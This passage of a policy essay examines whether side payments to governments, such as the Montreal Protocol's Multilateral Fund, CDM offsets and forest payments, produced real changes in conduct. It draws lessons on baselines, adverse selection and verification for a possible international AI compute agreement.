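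Article VIII may be an unusually favourable case. Hoffman, Baral and colleagues reviewed 224 studies of treaties' effects and combined the results of the 82 better ones in *International treaties have mostly failed to produce their intended effects* (2022). The exceptions were treaties on trade and finance, which include the IMF's, and treaties with enforcement mechanisms. An AI agreement without enforcement would resemble the treaties that failed, unless the payer could restrict the supply of chips as a penalty.

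### What a side payment does to the figures

Governments accepted Article VIII without a direct reward, so most of them presumably wanted to comply, at least somewhat. A side payment brings in governments that don't want to comply, which can make an agreement more effective even though it looks worse.

Suppose 30 jurisdictions each host 100 large training runs a year, and an agreement requires a government inspector to review every run before it starts. Ten careful jurisdictions would review 95 runs each without the agreement and 97 as members. Ten reluctant ones would review 20 each without it and 60 as members, but they join only if paid. The other ten review 10 each and never join.

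| | No payment | Payment |
|---|---|---|
| Members | 10 | 20 |
| Share of members' runs reviewed | 97% | 78.5% |
| Share of outsiders' runs reviewed | 15% | 10% |
| Gap between members and outsiders | 82 points | 68.5 points |
| Extra reviews because of the agreement | 20 | 420 |

The payment lowers compliance by 18.5 points and narrows the gap between members and outsiders, yet the agreement now causes 21 times as many extra reviews. Compliance can also fall without any such gain. If the reluctant jurisdictions took the money and went on reviewing 20 runs each, compliance would fall further, to 58.5%, and the number of extra reviews would stay at 20. An evaluator who sees a new member reviewing 60% of its runs needs to know whether it would otherwise have reviewed 20% or 60%.

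Payments could also make the effect easier to measure. A payer that cannot afford to invite 50 similar governments at once could draw lots to decide who gets the offer first. The draw would change who joins without otherwise affecting how governments behave, a kind of factor von Stein's correction lacked. Comparing all the governments invited early with all those still waiting would show the effect of the whole offer, including the payment. A lottery would not work for the United States or China, since neither would let chance decide when it got an offer and no other country is similar enough to serve as a comparison.

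### What to record before anyone signs

An evaluator of an AI agreement would first need several years of data on the conduct the agreement is meant to change, for both likely members and likely outsiders. Simmons and von Stein could have their dispute only because the IMF had recorded restrictions in the same way for signatories and non-signatories. For AI, the equivalent might be the share of large training runs that a regulator reviewed, the number of inspections, and the releases that a regulator delayed or stopped. A list of laws would not show whether anyone enforced them. The data should also include each jurisdiction's compute, since one unreviewed run at the frontier may matter more than a hundred small ones.

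The evaluator would also need a dated forecast of what each government would do without the agreement, preferably from people with no stake in the payment. Draft laws, regulators' budgets and the positions of opposition parties would help forecasters. These forecasts matter most for the United States and China, because each can be compared only with its own expected path. For other jurisdictions, measures of political will, such as votes on related laws and membership of related treaties, would help the evaluator find fair comparisons.

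The agreement can also change outsiders. If developers move training to jurisdictions outside the agreement and supervision there gets worse, comparing members with outsiders will make the agreement look more effective than it was. The evaluator therefore needs to know where each developer trained its models before the talks began, including on rented chips abroad.

Finally, the payer should keep a record of every offer, including those that governments refused and any rival offers it knows about. Without this record, nobody can later distinguish a government that turned down a good offer from one that never received one. The evaluator should collect all baseline data before the payer announces what it will reward, since the announcement may delay reforms.

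## Did the Montreal Protocol's fund bring in the countries that mattered?

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 is the best-known agreement that pays governments to take part, and its members have reported their conduct for decades. It restricts chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, which blocks most ultraviolet radiation from the sun. The most important were chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), used in refrigerators, aerosols and foam, and halons, used to put out fires. Members have phased out 99.5% of ozone-depleting substances, according to the Ozone Secretariat, which administers the treaty.

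The original treaty required rich countries to halve their CFC use by 1999. Developing countries that used less than 0.3 kg per person each year had ten more years to comply, and could increase their use in the meantime. Members could trade the chemicals only with one another. In London in 1990, members added a Multilateral Fund, through which rich countries pay the "agreed incremental costs" of developing countries' compliance (the extra cost of doing without the chemicals).

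Joining also meant accepting duties that could grow. Two thirds of the members can vote to speed up the phase-out of a chemical the treaty already covers, and the new schedule binds even those that voted against it. This is how the 50% cut by 1999 became a complete phase-out by 1996. Because a government that joined for the light early duties could soon face much heavier ones, Downs and colleagues' picture of governments choosing easy commitments fits this treaty less well than it fits most.

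### What China and India wanted

Before the London meeting, Mexico, Nigeria and Venezuela were the only major CFC users in the developing world that had joined. *The Experience of the Montreal Protocol* (DeSombre, 2000) explains that the absence of China and India worried the members because both countries could make the chemicals themselves, and one estimate from the period suggested that together they would account for a third of world CFC consumption by 2008. US diplomats also wanted them in because of their possible future use: the U.S. Department of State's *Cable State 29359 to Amembassy* describes their use at the time as relatively low but their potential use as substantial.

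In 1990 the Chinese and Indian delegations drafted joint terms. Rich countries would pay the incremental costs, developing countries would have about ten years longer to phase out the chemicals, and every country would have access to the substitutes. India cared most about access. Private Western companies owned the technology, and India wanted the treaty to make them share it. According to The Hindu, industrialised countries regarded this as blackmail, and the demand failed after China softened its position. The two countries had more leverage together, so India had to accept less once China seemed ready to settle.

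The London text promised technology on fair terms and recognised that developing countries' compliance would depend on receiving money and technology, but it did not oblige the companies to do anything. Weeks later, India's environment minister told the Rajya Sabha (1990), the upper house of parliament, that India did not object to the compromise on the speed of the phase-out.

The London meeting gave the fund $160 million for its first three years and allowed for up to $80 million more if other countries joined. Hansard (1991), the record of the British Parliament, reports that at the next meeting, in June 1991, the members welcomed China's announcement that it would join and raised the fund to $200 million. India joined a year later.

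The offer worked quickly, although India got little of the technology it had asked for. India Environment Portal's *Monkeying with money* reported that foreign companies would sell their know-how only in return for majority stakes in Indian firms. Development Alternatives' *The Montreal Protocol the first decade of the first global environmental agreement* criticized the fund's criteria for shutting out small Indian aerosol makers, which wanted to switch to hydrocarbons but could not afford to meet the safety standards.

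### How the fund calculates a payment

The incremental cost is the difference between what a business spends with the chemicals and without them. UNEP's *Report of the Executive Committee of the Multilateral Fund* (2025) sets out the current rules for hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs). These gases replaced many ozone-depleting chemicals, and the treaty now restricts them because they warm the climate. A manufacturer that uses HFCs can claim for new equipment, higher running costs, patents and the safe handling of flammable substitutes. A company that makes HFCs can claim for lost profits, dismantling its plant and compensating its workers.

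For most kinds of factory, the fund caps the claim at a fixed sum per kilogram of HFCs, with higher caps for small firms. The cap for household refrigerators is $13.76, of which running costs can normally make up no more than $5.75. A factory that uses 100 tonnes a year can therefore claim up to $1.376 million. If it needs $700,000 for equipment and $500,000 for running costs, the fund can pay the whole $1.2 million. If the equipment instead costs $1 million, the factory or its government has to cover the $124,000 above the cap.

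This payment depends on how much a country has to change, so a country that uses almost none of the chemicals gets very little. That avoids much of the waste of a flat offer. The Multilateral Fund's *Pioneering environmental change* shows that 91% of the money approved for individual countries has gone to the larger users. Equipment and chemicals have market prices, so it is harder for a government to exaggerate these costs than political ones.

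An Executive Committee of seven developing and seven developed countries decides what to fund. It works by consensus, but if it votes, a proposal needs two thirds of the members and a majority of each group, so neither donors nor recipients can impose a decision. China and the United States both had seats in 2025. UN agencies and the World Bank propose most of the projects, and the fund's own staff review them before the committee does. At its third meeting, the committee rejected every agency's work programme as confusing and overlapping. It can also be slow. It began discussing the HFC cost rules in 2017 and agreed most of them only in December 2024.

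During the grace period, a developing country could legally expand its use of CFCs, knowing that the fund would later pay to replace the new factories too. The cost rules did not at first address this. The country's use in 1995–97 would also set its first limit, so a country that grew faster could keep using more. In 1996 China asked for money to convert one halon plant while it was building others. The committee refused such requests and stopped paying to convert or close plants built after August 1995. The HFC rules likewise exclude capacity added after January 2020 or January 2024, depending on the country.

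Even so, DeSombre reports that by 1999 China made 90% of the world's halons, and that Malaysia was threatening to delay its CFC phase-out until it got more money. Some of the cuts the fund paid for only reversed growth that the prospect of payment had encouraged.

The fund will also pay some companies to convert twice. Many companies switched to HFCs when they gave up ozone-depleting chemicals, some with the fund's help, and they can now claim for giving up HFCs. Companies that paid for the first switch themselves can claim on the same terms, so the rules do not penalise them for having done so.

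### What it has cost

Donors pledged $5.14 billion between 1991 and the end of 2025. By then, the committee had approved $4.49 billion of spending and the fund had paid out $3.90 billion. The budget for 2024–26 was the largest so far, at $965 million, according to the Multilateral Fund. In November 2026 the members agreed on $695 million for 2027–29, made up of $360 million in new contributions and $335 million in unspent money.

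The treaty's expert panel estimated that developing countries would need $1.230 billion to $1.692 billion (allAfrica's *Rwanda*, 2026), and the new budget covers only 41% to 57% of that. According to EIA, an environmental campaign group, the United States had argued that the previous budget was too high and that the committee would probably approve little more than half of it. Both sides may be right, since a fund can have many approved projects to come and still spend slowly. But developing countries joined on the understanding that the money would cover their costs, and a shortfall gives them a reason to do less.

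### The fund, the trade bans and the substitutes

Barrett, whose study of payments to outsiders was discussed earlier, argued that the Montreal Protocol needed both a reward and a penalty. In Policy Exchange's *Negotiating the next climate change treaty* (2009), he explained that payments for incremental costs left developing countries no worse off for joining, while the trade bans would have left them worse off for staying out. In the joining condition, the fund raises *p* until it covers *c*, and the bans lower *u*. Governments could also defend the bans as fair because they had offered to pay the costs of joining.

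The trade bans covered the chemicals and products containing them, such as refrigerators. Negotiators also planned a ban on products made using the chemicals, but experts judged it impractical and members never adopted it. Barrett notes that members never had to impose the bans they did adopt. Outsiders believed the threat because members were worried about leakage, and cutting off trade would protect members' industries.

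DeSombre gives the fund more of the credit. The bans gave countries that did not make CFCs a good reason to join, because they would otherwise lose their supply. The bans had less effect on China and India, which could supply themselves and perhaps other outsiders. If a rival trading bloc had formed around these two producers, the bans would have been much weaker everywhere. On this account, the fund brought in the producers, and their membership made the bans effective against everyone else.

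The timing supports DeSombre, because the trade bans had been in the text since 1987 and China and India joined only after the fund existed. But the bans were also becoming more costly to outsiders. More than 70 countries had joined by the middle of 1991, and the ban on products containing CFCs was due to take effect in 1993, which mattered to any country hoping to export refrigerators. The best direct evidence is Zhao and Ortolano's *The Chinese Government's Role in Implementing Multilateral Environmental Agreements*, which found that the fund played a key role in China's decisions to ratify and comply. It also found that China was motivated by a wish to look like a responsible power, and that the agency in charge of the work wanted a larger role.

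Most substitutes for CFCs did not exist when the negotiations began, so the credit should not go to cheap substitutes instead. The chemical company DuPont had stopped looking for new ones in the early 1980s and started again only in 1986, after governments had signed a framework convention on ozone and were negotiating binding limits. Many substitutes initially cost five to ten times as much as the CFCs they replaced. Companies developed them because the treaty guaranteed customers, and a US tax on CFCs, which reached $5.35 a pound by 1995, soon made many of them cheaper than CFCs.

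The grace period helped developing countries in a way the early negotiators had hoped for but could not count on. These countries' first limit on CFCs took effect in July 1999, after companies in rich countries had paid for most of the research into substitutes. The substitutes made compliance cheaper for later members, but they existed partly because of the treaty.

### Would countries have made the cuts anyway?

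In 1997 the economists James Murdoch and Todd Sandler published the best-known study sceptical of the treaty's effect, which covered the cuts in CFC emissions that 61 countries made between 1986 and 1989, the year the treaty took effect. Richer and politically freer countries cut more, as the two economists expected if each country was acting in its own interest. They concluded that the treaty largely formalised reductions that governments were ready to make without it.

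This is plausible for the richest countries. The US Environmental Protection Agency estimated in 1988 that the treaty would bring the United States benefits of about $3.6 trillion, mostly from fewer deaths from skin cancer, at a cost of $21 billion. Acting alone would still have brought benefits of about $1.4 trillion. No single country could have solved the problem, as Sunstein (2007) points out in *Of Montreal and Kyoto*, but a country whose expected benefits so far exceeded its costs hardly needed an inducement to start.

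The objection to Murdoch and Sandler's conclusion is that their baseline may already include the treaty's effect, because from 1986 to 1989 companies knew that limits were coming and were changing their plans. Governments may similarly have lifted currency restrictions to accept Article VIII. DeSombre also argues that such a fundamental change in industry was inconceivable without international rules. That goes too far, because the United States had restricted aerosols on its own in 1978, but it is hard to believe that many countries would have gone from modest cuts to a complete phase-out by 1996 while their competitors carried on.

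More importantly for side payments, the study ends before the fund existed. It covers a period when rich countries were acting at their own expense, and the countries the fund was meant to attract had no binding limits for another ten years. Murdoch and Sandler may well be right about the agreement's founders, but we can't infer anything about China or India from their findings. The projections of CFC use in those two countries suggest that their baselines were rising steeply, so the fund had a lot to change.

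### CFC-11 from eastern China

The fund also paid to end CFC production. In 1999 the Executive Committee agreed to give China $150 million over about ten years to close its CFC factories. Reported world production of CFC-11, which is used to make insulating foam, was close to zero by 2006.

In 2018 Stephen Montzka and colleagues reported that somebody was probably still making CFC-11. The gas breaks down slowly, so its concentration in the air should have been falling at a steady or increasing rate. Instead, the decline had slowed by about half after 2012. The researchers calculated that emissions had risen by about 13,000 tonnes a year, or 25%. The difference in concentration between the northern and southern hemispheres had also widened, which pointed to a source in the north, and measurements in Hawaii suggested eastern Asia.

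Matthew Rigby and colleagues narrowed the search in 2019 with data from one station in South Korea and another in Japan. Air reaching these stations from eastern China carried more CFC-11 than before. The researchers modelled the winds and estimated that the region's annual emissions had grown by about 7,000 tonnes, mainly in and around the provinces of Shandong and Hebei. This explained at least 40–60% of the global rise. They could not locate the rest, because much of the world has no station close enough. Campaigners had also found Chinese foam makers who admitted that they used CFC-11 because it was cheaper.

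China inspected factories, closed illegal plants and prosecuted some of the people involved. By 2019 global emissions had fallen back to about their level before the rise. The fund's committee turned to stricter verification and enforceable licences and quotas, according to the Ozone Secretariat's *Statement by the Chair of the Executive Committee of the Multilateral Fund*. Progress on detection has been slower. The committee decided in July 2026 to pilot new monitoring projects, according to the Multilateral Fund's *Landmark decisions define the 98th meeting of the Executive Committee* (2026). But in November the treaty's members could not agree on the terms for countries that would host new stations. They still cannot explain why measured emissions of HFC-23, another gas the treaty controls, exceed reported ones.

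The violation shows that paying to close factories achieves less than it seems to if nobody checks whether others open later. It does not show that China took the money in bad faith, since small foam makers had a cheap way to break the law and the government stopped most of them once outsiders had found the problem. Rich countries had a similar problem in the 1990s, when smugglers brought in CFCs from countries that could still make them. Industry estimates put the black market at up to 20% of the CFCs then in use.

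### Do the same conditions hold for AI compute?

The ozone treaty benefited from having few producers, and AI chips clearly share this advantage, given the dominance of TSMC and ASML. A fund could pay suppliers for lost sales, much as the Multilateral Fund pays chemical makers for lost profits. But the treaty had to include every major producer, so a chip agreement would need China. Huawei cannot yet supply a rival bloc, which gives the payer some time to bring China in, though perhaps not much.

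The comparison is weakest on substitutes. Countries used CFCs for purposes such as refrigeration, which other chemicals could also serve. Monitored chips might likewise work just as well as unmonitored ones for a hospital, a bank or a Gulf state that wants data centres. But they are poorly suited to a government that hopes to lead in AI, because the agreement would restrict the capability it wants. DuPont also stood to profit from selling CFC replacements, while a frontier developer has no comparable product to sell if governments stop it from training larger models.

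A few dozen instruments were enough to detect cheating because CFC-11 lasts for decades and spreads around the world. Scientists could tell that somebody was cheating before they knew who or where. Even so, about six years passed between the rise in CFC-11 emissions and its discovery. That delay was tolerable because the ozone layer recovers over decades, but a developer might finish a dangerous AI training run in a few months. AI training also leaves no comparable trace in the atmosphere, and satellite images cannot show what a data centre's chips are doing.

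The Montreal Protocol's trade penalty was credible because imposing it would have helped members' own industries. A ban on chip exports, by contrast, takes customers away from the exporting companies, so they have a reason to lobby against it. Barrett (2008), in *Climate treaties and the imperative of enforcement*, had similar doubts about climate agreements, arguing that strong trade restrictions might lack both credibility and legitimacy. A chip ban would still be a serious threat to a country with no chip industry, as the CFC ban was to a country with no CFC plants.

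A trade ban on countries outside an AI agreement would affect China much as the Montreal Protocol's 1987 ban did, and that ban did not persuade China to join. The Protocol's fund then brought China in fairly cheaply, because most of what China needed was new equipment with a known price. An AI fund could pay for inspectors, monitoring hardware and lost chip sales on the same basis, but it could not price China's chance of catching up with the United States in a comparable way.

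## How much climate money paid for what would have happened anyway?

The Multilateral Fund mostly pays for equipment and lost production, which have market prices. Climate programmes more often pay a factory, forest owner or country for each tonne of carbon dioxide it emits below an *assigned baseline*, the payer's estimate of what it would have emitted without the money. If the estimate is too high, the recipient can be paid without reducing its emissions.

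Suppose two factories would each emit 80 tonnes without any payment. A payer estimates 100 tonnes for one and 60 for the other, and offers 10 for every tonne a factory emits below the payer's estimate. The first factory joins and collects 200 for carrying on as usual. The second stays out because it would have to cut 20 tonnes before it earned anything. The payer's estimates are correct in total, but it pays 200 for no reduction because only the factory it overestimated joins.

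### One baseline for many decisions

*Bigger is Better* (van Benthem and Kerr, 2011) models this problem for forests. Each owner knows what clearing a plot would earn, but the payer can only guess. In the invented example below, the payer offers 5 for each plot that it expects the owner to clear but that is still forest at the end.

| Plot | Profit from clearing | Without payment | Payer's forecast | Result |
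|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −2 | Stands | Cleared | Owner collects 5 for changing nothing |
| 2 | 3 | Cleared | Stands | No offer, so the owner clears it |
| 3 | 3 | Cleared | Cleared | Owner collects 5 and keeps the forest |
| 4 | −2 | Stands | Stands | No offer, and the forest stands |

The payer spends 10 and saves one plot. If it cut the price to 2 to save money, the owner of plot 3 would clear the land and the owner of plot 1 would still be paid. Van Benthem and Kerr show that this holds generally in their single-plot model. A lower price raises the share of money that goes to owners who change nothing, because those owners will accept any price.

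If one owner instead holds all four plots and the payer sets a single baseline of two standing plots, the two forecasting errors cancel. The owner earns 10 by keeping all four and gives up 6 in clearing profits, so it joins. The payer again spends 10 but now saves two plots.

When each plot had its own baseline in van Benthem and Kerr's simulations, 45% of the credits went to forest that would have stood anyway. With one baseline for every 100 plots, that share fell to about 2%, and the programme saved about two thirds more forest for slightly less money.

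Large baselines can still be badly wrong when their errors all point the same way and so do not cancel. If the payer in the example expected the owner to clear all four plots, it would pay 20 to save two. If it expected three to stand, it would offer only 5, less than the 6 the owner would give up, and the owner would stay out and clear both. When van Benthem and Kerr made the errors and the plots' values almost perfectly correlated, 38% of credits were spurious even with 100 plots per baseline.

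A payer can also deliberately set strict baselines. This usually improves the quality of the credits, but it drives away some owners who would have made real cuts. In *Scale and Transfers in International Emissions Offset Programs*, the published version of the model, van Benthem and Kerr (2013) conclude that such programmes can be better than nothing but never achieve the ideal outcome.

For AI, a baseline for a whole jurisdiction would stop a government from enrolling its careful developers and leaving out the careless ones. But a payer's errors would average out less than they do across many plots of land, because the payer would be predicting a single decision by the government on whether to pass an AI law.

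### Wind farms that needed no help

The largest programme to pay for emission cuts was the Clean Development Mechanism (CDM), which governments created under the Kyoto climate treaty in 1997. A project in a developing country earned one credit for each tonne of emissions it was supposed to prevent. Companies in rich countries bought the credits and used them to emit more than their limits allowed. A credit for a cut that would have happened anyway was therefore worse than a wasted subsidy, because it let the buyer emit an extra tonne.

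The programme required several reviews to prevent such credits. A developer had to submit a document showing that the project would reduce emissions below business as usual. An authority in the host country reviewed it, then an accredited private auditor, and finally the CDM's Executive Board. For renewable energy, the board compared the project's rate of return with a benchmark. With a 12% benchmark, a wind farm would pass if it earned 10% without credits and 13% with them. A developer who expected 14% without credits therefore had an incentive to report 10%, and the authorities often could not check the figures.

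Calel, Colmer and colleagues (2025), in *Do Carbon Offsets Offset Carbon?*, tested the result without estimating anybody's profits. Of the 1,346 Indian wind farms in their data, 476 had registered for credits. For each registered farm, they looked for an unsubsidised one that opened in the same state and year but was smaller, in a less windy place and further from a grid connection. If a developer built the worse farm without credits, the better one would almost certainly have been built without them too.

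For example, one registered wind farm in Gujarat had a capacity of 91.8 megawatts. Another developer completed a 7.5-megawatt farm ten miles away in the same year without credits, even though the smaller farm had weaker wind and was three miles further from a substation.

Of the 476 registered farms, 257 failed the test, and they accounted for 52% of the credits approved for Indian wind power. These figures are minimums, because the test misses farms that would have been profitable without credits but had no inferior neighbour for comparison. The board would have done better to hand out the credits by lottery. Calel and colleagues attribute this partly to the Indian authorities, which favoured projects that contributed most to development. These were often large farms in good locations, which were most likely to be profitable anyway. The board had neither the resources nor the political freedom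 to reject many of them.

The test could mislead if the supposedly worse farms had some hidden advantage, such as cheap land or a well-connected owner. That is unlikely to explain the results, because they held up when Calel and colleagues compared farms in the same village, with the same make of turbine or with the same type of developer. Calel and colleagues also extrapolate to the whole CDM, which implies that about 6 billion of its 10.65 billion expected credits were worthless. This estimate is much less certain, because Indian wind farms may not be representative of other projects, such as Chinese dams or Brazilian landfills.

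Chinese factories seem to have done even worse. Chen, Ryan and Xu (2025) found in *Firm Selection and Growth in Carbon Offset Markets* that emissions at firms with CDM projects rose by 49% after the projects began. The firms had forecast a fall of 20%, according to the researchers' summary in VoxDev, *Paying to pollute* (2025). Emissions at firms whose applications failed rose by 25%.

Chen and colleagues estimate that 35 points of the 49% came from selection, because the firms that joined were already growing faster than others. The remaining 14 points came from the projects themselves, which made the firms more efficient and so encouraged them to produce more. A payer that gives governments chips for adopting AI safety rules should expect something similar, since the governments keenest to join may be planning the fastest expansion, and the chips will speed it up.

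Liu and Martin (2016) studied more than 600 CDM projects at Indian manufacturers. After allowing for size and industry, they found no sign of the selection a payer might expect, in which applicants are more likely than other firms to have had falling emissions before they applied.

### When the by-product is worth more than the product

HFC-23 is a by-product of making a refrigerant called HCFC-22, and its measured emissions still exceed what governments report. The CDM's rules counted a tonne of it as 11,700 tonnes of carbon dioxide. Most producers in rich countries were already destroying it voluntarily because it was harmful and cheap to destroy, while producers in developing countries released it into the air.

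*Measuring the Clean Development Mechanism's Performance and Potential* (Wara, 2008) calculates what manufacturers of the refrigerant HCFC-22 could earn by destroying HFC-23, a byproduct. Making one kilogram of HCFC-22 could produce about 30 grams of HFC-23, and destroying that earned 0.35 credits, worth about €3.51 at €10 a credit. Destroying the gas cost about €0.09, and the refrigerant sold for about €1.60. The nineteen plants that joined made almost all the developing world's HCFC-22, and by the start of 2008 they had received more than half of all the credits issued.

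The plants also had a reason to make more of the by-product. In most cases the board based a plant's maximum credits on its output in the years up to 2004, but it had announced the programme in 2003. Munnings, Leard and Bento (2016) explain in *The Net Emissions Impact of HFC-23 Offset Projects* that managers therefore had a year or more to raise production or run their plants in ways that produced more waste gas. Wara found evidence that plants did so. Lambert Schneider later found that some plants cut production sharply, or stopped, once they had earned all the credits they could for the period.

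Calel (2011), in *Perverse incentives under the CDM*, argued that better estimates would not have solved this, because the board could not credibly refuse to pay. Suppose a developer can earn 4 in a clean business, 2 by making refrigerant, or 9 by making refrigerant and selling credits. The board announces that it will give no credits to new factories. But once the factory exists, it will emit 100 tonnes if the board refuses credits and 5 if the board approves them, so the board approves them. The developer foresees this and builds the factory.

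A government could do the same with AI by allowing a large data centre to run unsupervised and then asking for money to supervise it. The payer would probably rather pay than live with the danger. But Calel is too pessimistic about commitment, at least in this case. The CDM's rules excluded refrigerant plants that opened in 2003 or later, much as the Multilateral Fund excluded newer factories, and both bodies kept to their cut-off dates.

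Munnings and colleagues also dispute the view that the HFC-23 credits were mostly fake. Baselines stayed fixed while demand for refrigerant grew, so in later years many plants destroyed more gas than they received credits for. In 12 projects in China and Mexico, these uncredited cuts nearly equalled the excess credits. The estimate depends on how fast the plants would have grown without the programme, which nobody can observe, but the plants had no obvious reason to buy the destruction equipment without being paid.

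If Munnings and colleagues are right, the number of credits was about right but the price was far too high. Buyers paid 39 times the cost of destroying the gas. Even after China's government took 65% of the revenue in tax, a Chinese plant would have kept about €1.14 per kilogram at Wara's prices, after paying for the destruction. A fund that paid incremental costs, as the Multilateral Fund does, could have bought the same cuts for a small fraction of the price.

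New Zealand stopped companies from using HFC-23 credits in December 2012, and the EU did so in April 2013. The bans ended a bad bargain for the buyers but also removed the plants' reason to keep destroying the gas. Munnings and colleagues warned that the plants could release the equivalent of about 112 million tonnes of carbon dioxide a year if they left the programme.

### What happens to the land of losing bidders

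The US government pays farmers between $1.6 billion and $1.8 billion a year to take cropland out of production and plant grass or trees on it. Farmers bid for ten-year contracts in an auction. Researchers can observe selection much more directly here than in the CDM because they can also examine the losing bidders' land.

Aspelund and Russo (2024), in *Additionality and Asymmetric Information in Environmental Markets*, matched the bids to satellite images. They compared landowners who narrowly won with those who narrowly lost, since the two groups should otherwise be much alike. Three quarters of the narrow winners would have left their land uncultivated even without a contract.

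They then looked at all the losing bidders and found that those who had asked for less money were more likely to leave their land uncultivated anyway. This is textbook adverse selection, and it means that competition on price makes the problem worse. Aspelund and Russo estimate that social welfare would fall if the government switched to an auction that is efficient when every winner changes its conduct. An AI payer that invited governments to bid for chips and chose the cheapest offers of compliance would likewise tend to pick governments with nothing to change.

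The payer can improve on this by using facts it can observe, such as soil quality, which helps to predict whether a farmer would otherwise plant crops. Aspelund and Russo found that simple changes to how the auction scores bids could raise its benefits by $284 million per auction. For AI, the size of a jurisdiction's planned data centres might help to predict what it would do without payment.

People who would have complied anyway do not always enrol. Kelsey Jack and Seema Jayachandran pointed out in 2019 that joining a programme takes time and trouble, and that how much it takes varies between landowners for reasons unrelated to their plans for the land. An owner who intends to keep a forest will still turn down a payment of 5 if the paperwork and inspections cost 6. An owner who could earn 2 by clearing the forest will accept if the paperwork is easy. A demanding application can therefore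 reduce payments to people who would have complied anyway. It could also screen out a government with large data centres but few officials, which may be the sort of member technical help would change most.

The best evidence on forest payments comes from an experiment in Uganda. In *Cash for carbon*, Jayachandran, de Laat and colleagues (2017) chose 60 of 121 villages at random and offered their forest owners 70,000 shillings (about $28) per hectare a year to conserve their trees. A typical owner had two hectares, according to WTTW's *Cash for Carbon*. After two years, tree cover had fallen by 4.2% in these villages and 9.1% in the others. The researchers found no evidence that owners who enrolled had moved their tree-cutting to nearby land.

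About 96 of every 100 hectares of tree cover survived with the programme, and about 91 would have survived without it. So roughly 95% of the surviving tree cover in the programme villages would have survived anyway. Even so, *Cash for carbon* valued the delay in carbon emissions at 2.4 times the programme's cost.

### Paying governments to keep forests

Norway has tried this with whole countries. In 2008 it promised Brazil up to $1 billion for reducing deforestation in the Amazon. It promised Guyana up to $250 million in 2009 and Indonesia up to $1 billion in 2010.

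Brazil's first baseline was its average deforestation from 1996 to 2005, about 19,500 square kilometres a year. By 2008, after several years of stricter policing under President Lula, deforestation had already fallen to about 12,900. Brazil could therefore claim payment for a one-third fall that came before the fund financed any projects. The money came too late to have caused that policy, though it may have helped sustain it.

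It also gave Norway little influence over a government with other priorities. President Bolsonaro dissolved the fund's governing committees in 2019, Norway and Germany stopped paying, and deforestation rose to about 13,000 square kilometres in 2021. Lula restarted the fund when he returned to office in January 2023, and deforestation has fallen sharply since. Brazilian elections explain these changes far better than Norway's payments.

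Guyana had the opposite problem, because it had hardly any deforestation to reduce. A baseline based on its past would have left it with nothing to sell, so Norway agreed to a reference rate of 0.275% a year, about nine times Guyana's historical rate, with payments that shrank if clearing rose much above its recent level. This looks like the most generous baseline of all, though gold prices were rising and miners were moving into the forest. Anand Roopsind and colleagues compared Guyana with similar countries and estimated in 2019 that the agreement had cut tree cover loss by 35% between 2010 and 2015, preventing 12.8 million tonnes of carbon dioxide emissions. If Norway paid the full $250 million, that is about $20 a tonne. Tree cover loss increased after the payments ended.

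Indonesia stopped issuing new licences to clear certain forests in 2011 as part of its agreement with Norway. Ben Groom and colleagues estimated in 2022 that protected forest on dry land retained at most 0.65% more cover than comparable forest elsewhere. They found no effect on peat forests, which hold much more carbon. The total carbon saved was still worth between $339 million and $435 million at Norway's price of $5 a tonne. Norway had paid almost none of the promised $1 billion by September 2021, when Indonesia ended the agreement and complained that a payment was overdue. The two governments signed a new agreement a year later.

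It is hard to judge these agreements by their baselines alone. Guyana had the least realistic baseline but probably changed its conduct the most. The baseline set how much money Guyana could earn, and payments that shrank as clearing increased gave it a reason to limit clearing.

The Tropical Forest Forever Facility, which Brazil launched in November 2025, does not use such baselines. It is meant to pay countries about $4 a year for each hectare of tropical forest still standing, and to withhold payment on at least 100 hectares for each hectare they clear. A country with 10 million hectares would start with $40 million. If it cleared 10,000 hectares, it would lose at least $4 million, or $400 for every hectare cleared. Most of the money would go to forest that nobody was about to cut down, but a government would still lose money for each additional hectare it allowed to be cleared.

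The facility excludes the countries that clear forest fastest, those losing more than 0.5% in a year, until they slow down. Its larger problem is a shortage of money. The plan was to borrow $25 billion from governments, raise $100 billion from private investors, and pay forest countries from the profit on investing it. Governments had pledged less than $7 billion by the end of the launch conference. Norway's $3 billion, the largest pledge, depended on others contributing about $10 billion by the end of 2026.

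### Paying the countries that burn the most coal

Groups of rich countries chose members very differently for the Just Energy Transition Partnerships, which offer finance to governments that agree to move away from fossil fuels. South Africa came first, with $8.5 billion in November 2021. Indonesia ($20 billion) and Vietnam ($15.5 billion) followed in late 2022, and Senegal (€2.5 billion) in 2023. All but Senegal rely heavily on coal, so the payers were clearly choosing governments that would have to change to keep their promises. They also tried to recruit India, which burns far more coal than the others combined, but India did not sign.

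The offers were much smaller than they looked. Grants made up only about 4% of South Africa's package, and most of the rest was loans. Half of Indonesia's $20 billion was supposed to come from private banks. A loan at a slightly lower interest rate is worth far less than its face value, so *p* in the joining condition was a small fraction of the headline figure. Compliance costs were high, especially for South Africa, which was short of electricity and later postponed closing several of its coal plants until 2030.

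The money arrived slowly. France and Germany lent South Africa €300 million each in 2022, but an Indonesian presidential envoy complained in early 2025 that no American money had come. In March 2025 the United States withdrew from the partnerships with South Africa, Indonesia and Vietnam, while the other rich countries stayed in. The United States had promised about $1 billion to South Africa and more than $3 billion to the other two, mostly in commercial finance.

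The partnerships chose countries whose conduct mattered, so adverse selection is not to blame for this. They offered those countries too little, through a group that its largest economy, the United States, could leave after an election. An AI payer that concentrates on difficult jurisdictions will face the same high price, and those jurisdictions will remember that the United States did not keep its last promise.

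### When is it worth paying for nothing?

A payment scheme can be worth its cost even if some of the payments change nothing. If a payer gives each member 10 and a quarter of them change their conduct as a result, each change costs 40, so the scheme is worthwhile if a change is worth more than that. The Ugandan programme paid largely for trees that would have survived anyway, but the price per hectare was so low that the few extra trees it saved justified the spending.

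Economists also distinguish what a programme costs the payer from what it costs society. Suppose four farmers receive 10 each, joining costs each of them 2 in time and lost income, and one of them changes conduct in a way worth 12. The payer has spent 40 to get a benefit of 12. But most of the 40 is a transfer from taxpayers to farmers. The cost to society is the 8 that farmers lose by joining, so society is 4 better off. This is how Aspelund and Russo can find that most marginal contracts change nothing and still estimate a net gain of $126 million per auction. Counting costs this way is reasonable for a domestic programme, but a government that sends money or chips abroad will care much more about the total it pays out.

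Paying only for change can also seem unfair, because it gives nothing to those who behaved well from the start. Guyana, which had barely cleared its own forest, could reasonably object to Brazil earning money for clearing less of the Amazon. Paying this way also risks discouraging governments from behaving well. Van Benthem and Kerr cite a warning by the economist Jon Strand that countries still outside an offset programme may keep their environmental standards lax to raise their future baselines.

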